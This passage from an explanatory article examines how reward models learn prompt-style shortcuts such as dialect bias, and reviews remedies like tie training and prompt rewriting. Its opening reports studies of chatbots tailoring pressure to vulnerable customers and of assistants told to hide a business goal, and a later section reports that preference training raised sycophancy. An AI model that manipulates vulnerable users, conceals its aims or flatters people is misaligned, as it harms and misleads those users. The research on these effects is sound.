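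The 2026 figures are therefore not evidence that current models have learned from feedback to target people. If a model already exploited vulnerable customers more than others even when given no goal, that difference would appear in the two "no goal" terms and reduce τ. The figures do show that many current models can tailor pressure to a weakness shown in a single message, which makes it more plausible that feedback could reinforce this behavior. The low scores of the two newer GPT models suggest that a developer can train a model not to do it.

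A conversation alone may not reveal whether a push came from a business's goal or the model produced it without one. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to tell the two apart, a task on which guessing scores 50%. Programs trained on openly stated goals scored about 94% on new replies of the same kind, but only 53% to 61% when the assistant had been told to hide its goal. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the score on closed models from 53% to 84%.

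A developer with access to the model could run a more direct test by sending the matched messages, with no goal in the instructions, to a chatbot before and after training on user feedback. If exploitation rose more for the vulnerable customers than for the controls, the training would be the likely cause. The same comparison would work with matched prompts that differ only in style.

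## The same request in another dialect: tests of reward models

Dialect suits matched prompts well because a researcher can write the same question in two dialects, while prompts from real groups of users also differ in topic. Most dialect tests of reward models compare African American Language (AAL) with mainstream American English, the variety used on Wikipedia, for example. AAL is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. Some researchers call it African American English or African American Vernacular English.

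Reward models score the two dialects differently, but the most consistent differences depend on the dialect of the answer rather than the prompt. No study has traced these differences to a link between raters and the prompts they wrote.

### Writing a request twice

These tests adapt the matched-guise experiment from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in different dialects or languages and describe the speakers. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested chat models with 2,019 tweets in African American Language (AAL) that paid annotators had rewritten in mainstream English. The models rated the AAL versions as less intelligent and less polite, and the gap grew when both versions appeared together. With a reward model, researchers compare the scores it gives the two versions instead of descriptions.

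Rewriting by hand is slow, so Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a program for most of the rewriting in *Rejected Dialects*. They started from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, removed items that contained code, and translated the remaining 1,843 into AAL with two sets of ten rules. One set changes the grammar, turning "What is identity theft?" into "What identity theft?". AAL speakers had judged each of these rules to be right at least 91.4% of the time. The other set changes spelling to imitate pronunciation. AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

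Such rules are more likely to introduce an error in a long answer because they make more changes. If each change is correct 91.4% of the time and errors are independent, a text with ten changes would be free of mistakes only about 41% of the time. In the published examples, "types" became "tops" and "manage" became "manned".

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) used a program that rates how similar two texts are in meaning. AAL tweets and their mainstream rewrites scored 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But mainstream tweets with 5% of their characters replaced at random scored 0.96, so a high score doesn't rule out garbled text.

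A further control is to rewrite the original in standard English as well. If a chatbot does worse on both kinds of rewrite than on the original, the rewriting itself is probably the cause. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used this control in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, where a language model restated test questions in the voices of invented people. They also had a language model check that each new version still contained the information needed for the answer. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Elle included a standard-English rewrite in their tests of reward models.

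### A four-point drop in accuracy

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. A model gets an item right if it scores the better answer above the worse one. When the prompt and both answers were in AAL, all 17 models were less accurate than on the originals. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4.

The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the items a model gets right in just one of the two dialects, to check whether chance could explain a drop. Suppose a model gets 150 items right only in mainstream English and 76 right only in AAL. The net loss is 74 items out of 1,843, or 4 points. If dialect made no difference, the 226 items should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

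A significant drop still doesn't show that the models have a particular problem with AAL. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reworded RewardBench items in many ways, including ordinary paraphrases by a language model. A conventionally trained reward model lost between 4.9 and 11.8 points on the paraphrases, depending on the kind of item. The two studies used different reward models and items, but a 4-point loss is no larger than what a paraphrase in mainstream English can cause.

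Some of the failures look serious. For a prompt asking for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the answer "1234" higher in AAL. Other failures seem to come from the translation, which turned the correct answer to "Divide 45 by 9" into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5". The model scored the wrong answer, 22.5, higher. In four of the eight published examples, including this one, the translation rules changed only the answers, so the dialect of the prompt can't have caused the mistake.

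### The answer's dialect and the prompt's

Another experiment by Mire and colleagues separates the two effects. They compared the score of each mainstream answer with that of its AAL translation for the same prompt, once with the prompt in AAL and once with it in mainstream English.

They report the result as an effect size, Cohen's d. For paired texts, this is the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of those differences:

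d = mean(r_mainstream − r_AAL) / SD(r_mainstream − r_AAL).

If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the mainstream version scores higher in about 69% of pairs. An effect size is more informative here than a significance test, because with 1,843 pairs even a d of 0.05 would be statistically significant.

| Dialect of the prompt | Preference for the mainstream answer (d), range over 17 models | Average |
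|---|---|---|
| AAL | 0.34 to 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Mainstream | 0.39 to 0.96 | 0.62 |

Every model gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in AAL. A chatbot trained on these scores would therefore learn to answer AAL prompts in mainstream English.

The small difference between the rows is more relevant to prompt cues. In the invented coding assistant, the damage came entirely from the interaction c, the amount by which the prompt's style changed the preference between two answers. Here, an AAL prompt weakened the average preference for mainstream answers by only 0.05. The preference was weaker after AAL prompts in 13 of the 17 models, so most of them may adapt slightly to the user's dialect, but they mostly preferred the same answer whichever dialect the prompt used.

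That preference may suit many AAL speakers. *Finding A Voice* (2025) describes tests in which text chatbots that wrote in AAL did no better than mainstream ones, even among AAL speakers, though users preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations.

Bad spelling may also affect the models' scores more than dialect does. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The researchers acknowledge that tweets scored without a prompt are a poor substitute for a chatbot's answers. Still, if the models penalised AAL in general, most of them should have given the AAL texts lower scores here too.

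### One answer after two versions of the prompt

Elle changed only the prompt. The test used ten reward models from three developers and 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both dialects. The correct answer stayed the same word for word, and Elle measured

Δr = r(mainstream prompt, answer) − r(AAL prompt, answer).

A positive value means the answer scores higher after the mainstream prompt. The average was significantly above zero for five of the ten models and significantly below zero for three.

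The direction also depended on the subject. Averaged over all the models, Δr was +0.43 for problems about algorithms, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning, with no significant difference for maths (+0.04). Elle concludes that every reward model's dialect preference reverses depending on the topic. The published figures show this only for the average, which gives more weight to models with a wider range of scores. The effects are also small (d at most 0.25).

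Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a language model to follow requests, can reverse the gap. The research institute Ai2 built one reward model from the original Llama 8B and another from its instruction-tuned version. The average Δr was +0.41 for the first and −0.19 for the second, or about 0.35 and −0.31 standard deviations. With only one pair of models, chance or some other difference in training could have contributed. Ai2's larger model, built from an instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters, had a gap of only +0.03.

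These gaps are also less alarming than they look. Δr compares scores for two different prompts, so it includes the per-prompt offset that training on pairs leaves undetermined. A reward model could have a Δr of +0.41 for every answer and still rank them identically in both dialects. An arbitrary offset might well change sign with the topic or the starting model, as Δr does.

Elle warns that biases in a reward model pass into the chatbot trained on it, but an offset that shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally does harm mainly when a company compares scores across prompts. The test would need at least two answers to each problem to show whether an AAL prompt changes which answer the reward model scores higher.

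### Are the models penalising dialect words?

Elle tested whether reward models deduct points for words such as "wanna", which would be a simple explanation for a dialect gap. The models scored single words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of these appeared only in the AAL texts ("wanna", "lil") and others only in the mainstream ones ("Calculate", "regardless"). Nine of the ten models scored the AAL words higher, and the average gap was 0.24 standard deviations.

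If the models applied a fixed penalty to each dialect word, those words would also score lower on their own, and whole AAL prompts would lower the score whatever the topic. Neither happened, so the models must be responding to how words combine with each other or with the task.

But the result doesn't show that reward models favor AAL. The words aren't matched in meaning, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any dialect. The test also puts the words in the answer, while in the reasoning problems they were in the prompt.

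### Where the gaps could come from

One possible source is pretraining, a language model's initial training on a large body of text. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, estimate that AAL makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in general-purpose collections. They also find that most filters developers use to select good text are more likely to keep mainstream English than AAL.

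Models show the effects before they are trained on feedback. Elle found that nine language models that had only been pretrained all predicted AAL text less well than the mainstream version. On average, they gave each token a probability about 1.75 times lower in the AAL text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a similar pattern in six language models, which tended to continue AAL text in mainstream English.

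Reward models start out as language models and can inherit such biases from them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma language models on identical preference data. The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed early in training but did not close, and reducing it substantially took about 100,000 comparisons or more. The study did not test dialect, but the same design would show how much of a dialect gap depends on the starting model.

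The preference data could also be responsible. Raters may have marked down AAL answers, or the data may have contained too little AAL for the models to learn from. Mire and colleagues found little sign of AAL in the public datasets used to train their reward models, but they relied on an automatic classifier that makes many mistakes. Deas and colleagues had AAL speakers check web texts that the same classifier had given at least a 90% probability of being AAL, and the speakers found features of AAL in only 23%. Many of the texts labelled as AAL were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

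*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to tracing a bias to preference data. The researchers trained reward models on comments from a legal advice forum on Reddit, then put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical answers. A model built from Llama 2 preferred the "woman" version about 90% of the time. Such statements strongly affected reward models built from seven different language models, which the researchers take as a sign that the bias comes from the dataset. That is plausible, although the seven language models may have learned similar biases from overlapping pretraining text. The statements were in the answers, so they described the apparent author of the advice rather than the user asking for it.

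Reward models can show gaps of the size Mire and colleagues found even without a link between raters and prompts. According to their list of training data, two of their 17 models learned preferences only from the AI-scored answers in UltraFeedback, where the wording of a prompt couldn't indicate who had judged the answers. Yet these two models lost 5 and 6 points of accuracy on AAL, slightly more than average. They also favoured mainstream answers after AAL prompts, with effect sizes of 0.45 and 0.72. Pretraining, the scoring AI's preferences or faulty translation could each explain these results.

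### What a test of the shortcut would need

To test whether a reward model uses dialect as a sign of user type, a researcher would need two answers that different users are known to rank differently, such as a short one and a long one. Both should be in mainstream English, so that the answer's dialect doesn't interfere. The quantity to measure is

D = [r(x_AAL, short) − r(x_AAL, long)] − [r(x_main, short) − r(x_main, long)],

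where x_AAL and x_main are the two versions of the prompt. Any offset cancels, and D corresponds to c in the coding example. Measuring D for mainstream paraphrases as well would show how much it varies when only the wording changes.

A large D could still come from pretraining, so the researcher would also have to vary the feedback. They would train two sets of reward models from the same language model, on the same prompts and answers. For one set, people would judge answers to prompts they had written themselves. For the other, the same people would judge answers to randomly assigned prompts. The training data for both sets would therefore contain the same amount of AAL and come from the same pool of raters. If D were consistently larger when people judged answers to their own prompts, the link between writer and rater would be the likely cause.

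The researcher should first show the same answers to people who write in AAL and people who don't. If the two groups prefer the same answers, there is no difference in preferences for a reward model to learn.

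## Removing the shortcut while keeping useful adaptation

If such a test showed that a reward model favours short answers after lower-case prompts because developers type that way, the company would still have to decide whether to remove that preference. A chatbot that ignored how people write would lose some adaptation that users want. The available remedies differ in how much of that adaptation they preserve, and researchers have tested most of them on cues in the answer, not the prompt.

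### Three uses of style

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, study models that infer a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailor the answer to it. They use principles from three schools of moral philosophy to ask when this is acceptable. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) collects objections that the practice reduces people to "feature vectors", brings stereotypes about race, gender and age into the answers, and could help a system change people's behaviour. Part of the disagreement comes from treating three different uses of style as one.

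A prompt's style can show what kind of answer the user wants. Someone who types "capital of Peru?" probably wants a one-line answer, whatever kind of person they are, so the style is part of the request and not a spurious cue. A researcher can test for this by checking whether the same person wants a different answer when they write in a different style. In the invented coding data, style makes no such difference, since developers pick the short answer 80% of the time in either style.

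A chatbot can also use style to make an initial guess about the user and revise it as evidence arrives. Developers write 90% of the terse prompts in the original coding data, so a short answer is a sensible default. Suppose the user adds "I'm just learning Python", which 40% of newcomers and 1% of developers would write. The odds that the user is a developer fall from 9:1 to 0.225:1 (9 × 0.01 / 0.40), a probability of 18%. The chance that this user wants the short answer falls from 75% to 39%, so the chatbot should now explain.

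Using style to infer the type of user is harmful when the inference overrides what the user says. A chatbot would be doing this if it still replied with bare code to a prompt containing that sentence. Training could easily produce such a chatbot, because only about 25 of every 500 terse prompts would contain the sentence, which gives the reward model little evidence of how much it matters.

Current reward models also miss some explicit requests for a style. *RMGAP* (2026) tests them on four answers in different styles, with prompts that ask for each style in three wordings. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, scored 70% on average.

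A chatbot can reasonably adapt to style in two situations. The first is when the same person would want a different answer when writing that way. The second is when the chatbot uses style to make a guess that is accurate for current users, puts anything they say ahead of that guess, and lets it affect only what they can see and correct. For example, a newcomer who gets code without an explanation can ask for one. But a user who gets a lower salary recommendation because of an earlier conversation, as in the tests by Neplenbroek and colleagues, has no way to notice that it was lowered.

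### What ignoring style would cost

The coding example allows a direct comparison of three policies. The figures show how often users get the answer they would have picked.

| The chatbot's policy | Original users | After the phone app |
|---|---|---|
| Follow prompt style | 70% | 54% |
| Ignore style and always answer briefly | 55% | 55% |
| Know whether the user is a developer | 75% | 75% |

Ignoring style lowers results by 15 percentage points before the app's launch and raises them by one point afterward. It also favors some users over others, because everyone gets the answer that the majority likes. After the launch, ignoring style raises developers' results from 74% to 80% but lowers newcomers' results from 34% to 30%. If the company asked newcomers about their experience, their results would rise to 70%.

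Asking the user does better than guessing or ignoring in these figures, but they are based on the assumption that the answer to one question captures what the user wants. Real users are harder to classify, so the value of personal information has to be measured.

### Personalisation with real users

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. They talked to four models based on Meta's Llama without knowing which was which:

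- The original model had no further training on PRISM.
- The pooled model learned from all participants' choices together.
- The personal model learned from the same choices, but also had a separate learned vector for each user, which takes the place of ten extra tokens in front of the prompt.
- The prompted model received a written description of the user, based on demographics alone or on past conversations too.

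| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating compared with the original (out of 100) | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 characters |
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |

Users preferred the personal model, but most of its advantage came from training on any PRISM data, and individual data added about 1.5 points to the rating. The pooled model may also have been personalising. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to send different prompts, so a model trained on pooled data can learn which answers go with which kinds of prompt. The coding example involves the same mechanism, but here it may be useful.

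They didn't test that explanation, and length accounts for much of the pooled model's success. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds that it was chosen by 1.57. An extra 49 characters would therefore multiply them by about 1.25, close to the pooled model's 1.31. The personal model's advantage remained significant after adjustment for length, which is better evidence that knowing the individual helps.

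Training on preferences also had drawbacks. On ten-point scales, the two trained models scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for acting like a friend rather than a tool. Participants rewarded both traits, so a personalised model can be popular without serving its users well.

The participants also preferred to be asked about their preferences. On average, they rated the acceptability of methods that use explicit ratings or stated preferences at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. Inferring someone's type from their punctuation would fall into the second group. People needn't be asked often, since 92% of participants agreed that a description of their preferences from two years earlier still fitted them.

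### When the group replaces the person

The case for invariance is stronger when a model uses information about a group in place of information about the individual. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) had seven language models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, on behalf of 1,000 of its respondents. The models received no information about the person, a profile with facts such as age, education and occupation, or an invented conversation based on that profile.

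For five models, the profile brought the answers closer to the person's real ones, raising the average correlation by 0.03 to 0.27. To see whether the models were describing the individual or the group, the researchers counted how often

‖M − G‖ < ‖H − G‖,

where M is the model's set of answers, H is the person's real answers, and G is the median answers of a demographic group the person belongs to. The inequality holds when the model's version of a person is more typical of the group than the person really is. Answers from another member of the same group would satisfy it about 50% of the time. With profiles, the rate reached 80.8% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for Qwen2.5-72B.

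A high rate is not necessarily a mistake, because a group's typical answers are a good guess when a model has only someone's age and education. The Qwen2.5-7B results are clearer evidence of harm. The profile moved the model's predictions towards the group's answers for 69.4% of people, and it lowered the correlation between predictions and real answers from 0.60 to 0.55.

Conversations reduced the average stereotyping rate from 66.2% to 43.8%, and three of four models showed a similar shift when tested on 80 real PRISM conversations. But less stereotyped answers were not always more accurate. GPT-5.1's rate fell to 32.4% with conversations, yet its answers had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.57 with people's real answers, slightly below the 0.58 it achieved with no information.

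The profiles stated demographic facts, so this is not a test of prompt style. A demographic guess based on style would be less certain, so it would be an even worse substitute for what the user says.

### Changing how the data are collected

Assigning prompts to raters at random removes the link between prompt style and rater before training starts. In the coding example, the short answer would win 55% of the time after both terse and polite prompts. The reward model could no longer learn to guess the type of user from style, but it could still learn what users want from a given prompt, because any rater can see that "capital of Peru?" calls for a short answer. However, raters must judge what somebody else wanted, and the result depends on the majority's taste.

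Having several types of user rate the same prompts shows how much they disagree. If developers and newcomers differ by 50 percentage points, 100 judgements from each group are plenty, since the typical error in the difference is about 6 points. Detecting a five-point difference reliably takes about 1,600 judgements from each group. However, newcomers may struggle to judge answers to questions they would never ask.

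Simulated raters aren't yet a good substitute for human raters, though they would be cheaper. When GPT-4o read participants' PRISM-X conversations and ranked the models on their behalf, it picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings identified the same favourite as their rankings 69% of the time.

A stable identifier for each rater, even an anonymous one, would let the company compare the same person's choices after terse and polite prompts. In the coding log, users pick the short answer 40 percentage points more often after terse prompts than after polite ones. Within any one user's history the gap is zero, so style predicts the choice only because it indicates who is writing. If the gap persisted within users, a terse prompt would probably be a sign that the user wanted a short answer, although the gap could also arise because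 people type differently for different tasks. Identifiers make logs more sensitive, and many users leave too few ratings for this comparison.

They also make personal vectors possible, but these don't fully solve the problem. The personal model in PRISM-X minimises

α · (loss with the user's own vector) + (1 − α) · (loss with a generic vector),

where α is between 0 and 1. New users get the generic vector. That part of the training uses everyone's choices without identifying who made them, so it can learn the same shortcut as the pooled model.

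A company can compare thumbs up and thumbs down ratings within a user or a type of conversation, so that a harsh user's thumbs up counts for more than a generous user's. Like the earlier corrections for generosity, this leaves the interaction c unchanged and discards real differences in quality.

To check whether any of these changes worked, the company can leave a whole group, such as terse newcomers, out of training and then test the reward model on that group. An average over all users would hide the model's errors on terse newcomers. The company needs to know users' types to run this test. It should include the group in the final training run, because leaving out terse newcomers permanently would remove the overlap that a better model needs.

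### Ties between answers

If a company already has the data, it can change the training instead. Tie training adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant ways and randomly labels one answer in each pair the winner. Moya and colleagues developed it from their analysis of why preference training learns spurious features.

With one useful feature c and one spurious feature s, their approximation for the weight on the spurious feature becomes

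w_s = (2 / β) · (Σ_cc · μ_s − Σ_cs · μ_c) / (Σ_cc · Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

Here μ_c and μ_s are the average amounts by which chosen answers exceed rejected ones on the useful and spurious features, respectively. Each Σ is the average product of two such differences, so Σ_cs measures how the two features vary together. The term with μ_s is "mean bias", which arises when chosen answers have more of the spurious feature. The term with μ_c is "correlation leakage", in which weight meant for the useful feature ends up on the spurious one.

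The formula also applies to a prompt cue that enters through an interaction. In the coding example, let shortness S be the useful feature and S·T the spurious one. Then μ_c = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, μ_s = 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25, Σ_cc = 1, and Σ_cs and Σ_ss are both 0.5. With β set to 1, the weight on S·T is 2 × (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.25 = 1.6, close to the exact value of 1.72. Mean bias contributes 2.0, and correlation leakage subtracts 0.4.

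In this approximation, the two terms can also cancel completely if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with useful features alone and the model can measure those features. They don't cancel in the coding log because it doesn't record the user's experience, which drives the choices.

A tie works because its random label makes any confident preference costly. If m is the difference between the two scores, the average penalty is

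−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is 0.69 when m is 0 and 1.13 when m is 2. Training therefore pushes the model towards indifference between the two answers, and the only way to get there is to put less weight on the features that differ. In a simple case with ties making up a quarter of the data and varying five times as much in the spurious feature (measured by variance), the theory predicts that at most 37.5% of the spurious weight remains.

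In the experiment where a model chooses between hotels, ties greatly reduced the damage from irrelevant features such as the size of the lobby.

| Accuracy | Same association as in training | Association removed | Association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

A model that completely ignored the irrelevant features should score about the same in all three columns. The remaining differences suggest that some reliance on those features is left or that the tests vary in difficulty. Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties at scale as an open problem and haven't yet tested the method on natural preference data.

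Choosing the ties carefully makes them more effective. A tie's effect on the model is proportional to tanh(m / 2), where m is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. This value is 0.10 when m is 0.2 and 0.76 when m is 2, so a tie whose answers the model already scores equally has no effect. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) ranked candidate ties by the size of m, which requires only running the model. With 500 ties and a reversed association, accuracy on hotels was 92.1% using ties selected this way, compared with 74.6% using randomly chosen ties. In a second task, where safe answers usually contained more emojis during training, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The method needs an existing pool of reliable ties, and all the cues in these experiments were in the answers, not in the prompts.

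### A tie that reaches the prompt

Both papers define a tie as two answers to the same prompt. If the answers are equally long, S·T is the same for both, so the tie has no effect on the shortcut in the coding example. If one is short and the other long, the tie affects the shortcut, but most users care about the difference, so the pair isn't really a tie. After a terse prompt, such a tie also pushes a + c towards zero, which can remove a legitimate preference for short answers along with the shortcut.

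Weakening the shortcut may not change the chatbot much either. Suppose the company adds one tie between a short and a long answer for every real comparison. The short answer's win rate falls from 75% to 62.5% after terse prompts and rises from 35% to 42.5% after polite ones, which cuts c from 1.72 to 0.81. But with β at 0.1, the trained chatbot would still favour short answers to terse prompts by about 165 to 1 and long answers to polite prompts by about 20 to 1.

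A more useful tie would hold the answer fixed and change the prompt. The company would write a request in two styles, attach the same answer to both, and label one combination the winner at random. In the coding example, the score differences are

r(terse, long) − r(polite, long) = b,
r(terse, short) − r(polite, short) = b + c.

Ties for both answers push b and b + c towards zero, and therefore c too. The real comparisons still determine a, the general preference for short answers. Since the ties also remove the offset b, they should work for reward models trained on single ratings, where b itself does harm.

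This construction follows from the algebra, but neither paper tests it. It would also need care in methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the chatbot without a separate reward model. The implied score in these methods leaves out a term that depends on the prompt, and this term doesn't cancel between two prompts. The company could instead penalise D², where D is the short-minus-long score gap after one prompt minus the same gap after the other, as in the proposed dialect test. This removes every term that depends only on the prompt. D is also a better basis than m for selecting ties, because a large m could come from a harmless offset.

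These ties have the same drawback as invariance. If the reward model has no information about who is a developer, it will learn that 55% of all users want the short answer and apply that rate to everyone. If it has that information, the ties can remove the effect of style while keeping the effect of experience. The ties should cover only style differences that don't indicate what kind of answer the user wants. A tie between "capital of Peru?" and a long, formal version of the question would train the model to ignore a useful signal.

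### Rewriting the answers

Counterfactual augmentation adds altered copies of training examples to show the model which features shouldn't matter. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used it in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to target five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took comparisons in which neither answer showed it, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one.

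To measure the effect of the additional training, the researchers made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and had three people judge each pair. The reward models' choices differed from the majority's on 39.4% of pairs before the training and 32.5% after it. The average gap between how often models and people chose the altered answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

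Disagreement between the reward models and people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured those two features more than people did, so the extra examples overcorrected. Training on examples in which the feature always loses keeps lowering its score, whereas training on ties stops doing so once the two responses score equally.

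This method doesn't reduce the chatbot's reliance on a cue in the prompt. In the coding example, adding comparisons in which long answers lose would raise the short answer's lead by an amount k in both styles, to 1.10 + k after terse prompts and −0.62 + k after polite ones, so the difference would still be 1.72. If k exceeded 0.62, the chatbot would answer everyone briefly and the shortcut would seem to be gone, but newcomers would be worse off than before.

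### Rewriting the prompts

The equivalent method for prompts is to copy each comparison and rewrite the request in another style, keeping both answers and the recorded choice. If every comparison in the coding log appeared once in each style, the short answer would win 55% of the time after either style of request, and c would be zero. The adversarial reward model from the HH-RLHF experiment is also meant to hide information about the prompt, but a person can inspect the changes that rewriting makes.

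In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a tool that could supply the rewrites. It has about 743,000 invented user profiles that specify habits such as capitalisation, punctuation, typing errors and emojis. A language model rewrites a prompt to match a profile and is meant to keep the request the same. They used the rewritten prompts to train a chatbot to imitate example conversations, not to learn from preferences, so their experiments are indirect evidence.

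Researchers trained versions of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, on about 80,000 conversations each. On a test of following instructions, the version trained on the original conversations scored 67.9%. The version trained on restyled prompts with the original answers scored 64.1%, and the version trained on restyled prompts with new answers written for each prompt's user scored 69.7%. Neither change measurably improved how well the models handled messy prompts.

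The new answers made the chatbot more responsive to style. Compared with training on the original conversations, the correlation between the formality of the prompt and the answer rose from 0.38 to 0.46, and the correlation for emojis rose from 0.13 to 0.39. The content of the answers remained about as stable. Restyled prompts can therefore teach adaptation if the answers change with them. Repeating the same answers should teach the chatbot not to adapt, but Doan and colleagues report these correlations only for the version with new answers.

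Imperfect rewriting may explain why the original answers did worse. By a strict check, only about three in four restyled messages kept exactly the same request. Ordinary paraphrasing can also fail. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski dropped 50 of 519 prompts from their test of rewording because a language model produced no valid paraphrase of them. In preference data, changing the request could make the recorded choice wrong.

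Rewriting can also leave detectable patterns in prompts. Doan and colleagues found that a trained classifier could tell their rewrites from real messages. If a company mixed the two, a reward model could learn to ignore style in rewritten prompts but still use it in real ones, the only kind it would receive after release. The company would therefore have to test the finished model on matched prompts that people had written.

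### Making the guess visible

A developer can put a guess about the user into words instead of removing it. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o inferred why people had preferred certain answers, choosing from 25 features such as conciseness and vividness. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict these features from the prompt alone. For each new prompt, a language model turned the predictions into written instructions for the chatbot.

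The method was meant to stop repeated training from pushing every answer towards the most popular features. It raised the chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard comparison with another model's answers, by 7.66 percentage points over the starting model. Training with a separate reward model raised it by about two points less.

Like a reward model, the classifier could learn that terse typists want short answers, so the method doesn't remove the shortcut. But an instruction such as "give a concise answer without explanation" is easier to inspect than a number inside a reward model. If the chatbot showed users the instruction, a newcomer could correct it once instead of receiving the wrong kind of answer each time.
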